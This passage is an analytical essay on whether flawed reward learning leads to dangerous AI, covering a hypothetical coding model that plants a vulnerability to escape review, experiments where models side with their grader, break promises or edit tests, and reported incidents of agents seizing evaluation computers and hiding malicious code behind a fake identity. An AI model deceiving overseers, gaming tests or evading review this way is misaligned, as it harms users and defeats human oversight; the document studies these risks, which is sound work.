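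Above all, the reference policy must be safe enough for a hundredfold increase in harm to be acceptable. Imitating people doesn't ensure this, since people sometimes do great harm and the imitation may add its own errors. For low-stakes decisions, developers could measure the harm and choose q accordingly. But the bound guarantees that a 1% quantilizer will cause a catastrophe less than once in a million decisions only if the reference policy causes one less than once in 100 million, and testing alone could hardly establish a rate that low.

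## Which sense the arguments that reward learning will fail need

The best-known argument that reward learning will fail starts from the fact that no model of human choice is right. The later steps are that the learned reward is therefore wrong, that a strong optimizer finds the error, and that the resulting system acts against people's interests. Statistical misspecification establishes only the first claim. Each later step needs its own premise, which is sometimes false.

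| Step | Premise | A case where the premise fails |
|---|---|---|
| The learned reward is wrong in a way that matters | The error changes the order of policies | An observer who misjudges how noisy a driver is infers differences three times too large, but the order stays the same |
| Optimization finds the error | The optimizer can reach the policies that the error favours | Best-of-four sampling almost never draws the overrated string Z |
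| The system seeks high reward in new situations | The trained system pursues the reward | An agent trained to collect a coin learns to run to the right |
| People suffer serious harm | Nobody corrects the system in time | Developers keep retraining a system whose individual decisions have little effect |

If any wrongly ordered pair of policies counts, nearly every imperfect reward is hackable, so the premise about ordering is easy to satisfy. But the argument needs an error that makes a much worse policy look better, as the slightly wrong discount factor did in the detour example.

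None of the later steps involves human choice. The argument works just as well if the error comes from too few comparisons, or from answers that the data never covered. Proving that people are not Boltzmann-rational therefore doesn't establish the danger, and a perfect choice model would not remove it. The argument requires a reward that is inadequate for decisions when a strong optimizer uses it. It also requires two claims, one about the system's goals and one about correction, that neither sense of "well specified" covers.

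### Code changes that get deployed

Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind and co-authored several of the studies of human models described earlier, works through the whole argument with one example in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). She credits the example to her colleague Rohin Shah. A model writes code and gets good feedback when people deploy its changes. The changes are efficient and pass the tests, but some have subtle faults that evaluators struggle to catch. The reward inferred from this feedback becomes "produce code changes that get deployed", whether or not the changes do what people want.

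The developers come to trust the model and use it for AI research. It needs to run experiments, so they give it more permissions and no longer read every change. The model's best way to get its changes deployed is now to slip a vulnerability into the company's code that lets it deploy later changes without oversight.

The reward in this example is wrong from the beginning, but the error may not matter until the environment changes. Suppose reviewers reject most careless work, so careful work gets ten changes a day deployed and careless work gets four. A reward that counts deployed changes is then higher for careful work, which users also prefer. Once review stops, careful work still gets ten changes a day deployed, but someone making trivial changes can deploy 1,000, so the same reward is now higher for trivial changes.

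Dragan describes several ways to end up with such a reward. The raters may see only part of what happened. For example, a diner may approve of a restaurant booking without knowing that the assistant hacked the system and took someone else's table. But a reward can also go wrong when the raters make no mistakes. Some things, such as persuasion by a tutor, are good in small amounts and bad in large ones. Suppose an amount x of persuasion is worth 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and the training data contain only amounts between 0 and 0.5. A reward that is linear in x fits these data closely, with a slope of about 1.5. If the system can later choose any amount up to x = 4, it maximizes the learned reward by choosing 4, where the true value is −8. Here the choice model may be perfect, and the error comes from the class of candidate rewards together with the narrow range of the data.

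In 2024 Dragan thought that developers were already training on imperfect rewards, and that this did little harm because the stakes were small and nobody could optimize those rewards well in new situations. AI systems have become much more capable since then. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports one measure that Paul Christiano cited in a lecture that November. AI systems could acceptably complete around 40% of a set of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours, up from under 2% a year earlier.

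### Knowing what people want

A common objection to Dragan's example is that a model clever enough to plant the vulnerability would understand that nobody wants this, and Dragan agrees. Around 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would clear away a carefully built house of cards because it lacked common sense. Asked about that case, Google's language model Gemini infers that the person probably cares about the cards.

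Dragan answers that a model can know what people want without that being its optimization target. Developers train the model on a reward fitted to human feedback, and that reward may count deployed changes. The model's knowledge of what people want is elsewhere in the network, and Dragan says nobody knows how to extract it and make it the target.

Developers could try asking the model. Dragan calls this promising but gives an example of the difficulty, in which a model is asked whether to make people merely think they are happy if giving them better lives would be hard and costly. The model says no when told to explain its answer, but yes when told to answer only yes or no. Rubrics scored by a language model do put some of this knowledge into the reward, but the target is then the grading model's verdict, and a policy can still find answers that get a good verdict without deserving one.

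Better understanding can even make the problem harder to correct. A system that wants its changes deployed, and knows that people would object, has a reason to hide what it is doing. If it sincerely believed people wanted more changes, it would have no such reason, so people would have many chances to notice the misunderstanding. Dragan adds that developers should train systems to ask for oversight of consequential decisions.

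Another doubt is whether a model trained under review could work out what to do without it. Dragan considers this the crux because she thinks the large risks arise only when models can pursue a goal coherently in unfamiliar situations. She suggests that a model might acquire this ability before any reward training, since predicting what people write and do is easier for a model that can work out how someone would pursue a goal. Reinforcement learning would then only have to happen to direct that planning toward some goal that looks good in training.

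### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

So far the argument has assumed that a system trained on a reward will try to obtain it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrary view, citing the AI researcher Alexander Turner. Turner set out the view in 2022 that a model can reliably act in ways that earn high reward without reasoning about reward or even representing the concept.

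The mechanics of training make this plausible. In the simplest policy-gradient method, the developers sample an answer y to a prompt x and change the policy's parameters by

step size × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log π(y | x).

The gradient is the direction that makes y more likely, and the reward determines how far to move in that direction. The policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input, and the developers can delete the reward model once training ends. Only the habits that the updates strengthened remain. Højmark and colleagues describe a medical classifier that appeared to recognize pneumonia but had learned to recognize which hospital took the X-ray.

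Turner's objection does not apply to every use of a learned reward. Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model to choose each answer, and a planner can use it to search for high-scoring actions. Both are built to select for high learned reward. A language model trained by reinforcement learning and then deployed without the reward model selects for high learned reward only if training has given it that goal.

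The objection weakens the case for harm, since a flawed reward may still produce a well-behaved system. A coding model rewarded for deployed changes might learn to write good code, along with a few bad habits from faults the evaluators missed. But the objection weakens the case for safety just as much. Suppose the developers repair the reward in Dragan's example, so that every sound change scores 1 and every faulty one −1. Reviewers now catch every fault, so only good code gets deployed. A policy whose goal is good code and one whose goal is deployment then behave identically in training and earn the same reward, so nothing in training favours the first over the second. When review stops, the second has a reason to plant the vulnerability.

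The repaired reward is adequate for decisions in the training environment and could even be exactly the intended reward, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained system has the intended goal. Better coverage, which helps identify the right *reward*, helps with goals only if the new situations lead the two policies to act differently during training.

### Testing whether models follow the grader

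Whether trained models pursue what is graded is partly an empirical question. It is hard to answer by observing them, because when the grader rewards helpful work, a model whose goal is to please the grader acts the same as one whose goal is to help users. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether their behaviour changed.

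They made two copies of each model and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. The documents describe what each party likes but never how AI systems respond. The measure is

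The measure is how often a style appears when the grader likes it and users don't, minus how often it appears when users like it and the grader doesn't.

It is positive for a model that sides with the grader and negative for one that sides with users. The researchers usually express it as a difference in log odds, so that rates near 0% or 100% can still be compared with other rates.

In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so the documents had to describe two parties with opposing preferences. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may doubt the statement or recognize that it is being tested.

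To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly indicated that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this error to weak training of that version, since the original model already leaned towards the grader.

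They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's pull on the model, relative to that of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. The differences in pull among those three hardly changed. The grader's gain was pronounced on two of the four main evaluations and uncertain on the other two.

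Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broken promises if the grader rewards finishing | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
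|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before reading the documents, so the belief that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behavior. A second test, in which the model can falsify a regulatory report, produced the same pattern.

Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two open models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the tests. On one feature of Python style, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them.

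These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* produce a model whose behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens. The trend over training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints had not gone through safety training. Training on invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is ambiguous, because the documents may not have instilled the belief. Even so, the null result on Olmo 3 is a reason not to assume that the trend in o3 is general.

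The experiments also have little to do with misspecified models of human choice. The grader in the documents is an automatic code checker, and an AI can learn to follow one without anyone fitting a Bradley–Terry model. The experiments are relevant to the premise about goals, and where the reward comes from hardly matters to that premise.

A model that follows *whatever* the grader rewards also differs from Dragan's coding model, which keeps pursuing deployed changes after the grader has gone. The first is easy to steer while people control the grader, as the late checkpoint's 9% shows, but its behaviour is hard to predict once there is no grader or the model finds a way to seize control of the grading. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by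 channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that, if flawed training is going to produce some unwanted motive, developers should try to make it a harmless form of reward-seeking rather than a wish for long-term power. Pursuing the reward therefore does not by itself lead to catastrophe.

### Which traits training spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, suggests one reason a model might start to follow its grader. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and they report that it held up across several training pipelines and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

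*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), from the month before, approaches the question with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. It uses the same idea as the analysis of drift penalties. As t, the inverse of the penalty's weight, rises, a trait's share of the answers changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the learned reward. A trait can therefore spread without being rewarded itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that score well. In the paper's test on a small simulated policy, whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions, a trait that correlated with quality became more common, one that correlated negatively became rarer, and one that no action displayed could not spread.

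Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve reasoning about the grader, and these attempts score 0.1 more on average than the rest. If that advantage persisted, the share would reach 90% after t rose by 44. If the share started at one in a million, t would have to rise by 160, less than four times as much. Rarity therefore delays such a trait less than one might expect, though in practice training may never sample something so rare.

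In *Physics of RL*, which also uses a toy model, variety plays a similar role. The less likely a model is to reason about reward initially, the more varied its training has to be for that reasoning to become dominant. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task, each with its own useful habit. Training strengthens each of those habits on only 1% of the tasks, while every task strengthens the habit of finding out what the grader wants.

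This work explains how reward-seeking could emerge, but the formulas apply equally to desirable traits. If trying to do what users want earns more reward than reasoning about the grader, it will spread faster. Which one earns more depends on the reward, so errors in the reward do matter for the goals a model learns. When graders accept bad work that looks good, reasoning about the grader has an advantage it would otherwise lack.

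### Whether anyone corrects the system in time

The most prominent recent statement of the pessimistic view is a set of three lectures that Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave in Toronto in November 2026. The published version, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), opens with the claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. Christiano would put the chance at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, but hopes that it is much lower in practice and stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. In September, according to Infobae, Christiano had estimated the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4%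 within one year and 15% within three.

The argument, as Wiblin's introduction to the lectures summarizes it, is that training produces models that want high scores, that these models increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and that penalizing the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. One piece of evidence is that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports another incident, from a test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. It then tried to hide this from the project's maintainer, and created a second identity, posing as a user, to argue that the request was reasonable.

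Christiano's argument relies on the premises about optimization, goals and correction, and does not require a wrong model of human choice. The incidents support the first two premises, since the agents found unintended ways to score and worked around people who stood in the way. But a system can also break rules because its goal is to finish the task, regardless of the score, and the incidents alone don't show which goal the agents had. They also don't show that correction will fail, since people discovered what had happened in both cases.

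Christiano relies on a forecast for that premise. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi quotes him as expecting AI to improve very quickly and doubting that risk assessment and governance are mature enough for people to notice when things start to go wrong. A machine like the one in the off-switch game would invite correction only while it remained uncertain about what people want.

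The optimists' strongest reply is that developers are already correcting the problem. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a benchmark by the security startup Gray Swan that counts how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1% of the time. Several other companies' models cheated more than 10% of the time, so the lower rates show that training a capable model does not inevitably make it cheat often. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking signs of misbehaviour throughout reinforcement learning and again after deployment, which gives the company chances to intervene before small failures grow.

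This is evidence against the claim that nobody can correct such systems, and it covers models far more capable than those of 2024. But Gray Swan says the rate should be very close to zero, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day. A rate of 0.8% may be tolerable if someone can undo the damage, but not if one successful cheat gives the agent the power to deploy code without review.

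Low rates in tests may also be partly due to models recognizing that they are being tested. OpenAI acknowledges this concern, but in one of its studies, models that often reasoned about being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. These results support using such tests for the kinds of misbehaviour that developers know to look for. They are weaker evidence about a system like Dragan's coding model, which behaves well until it has the permissions to misbehave.
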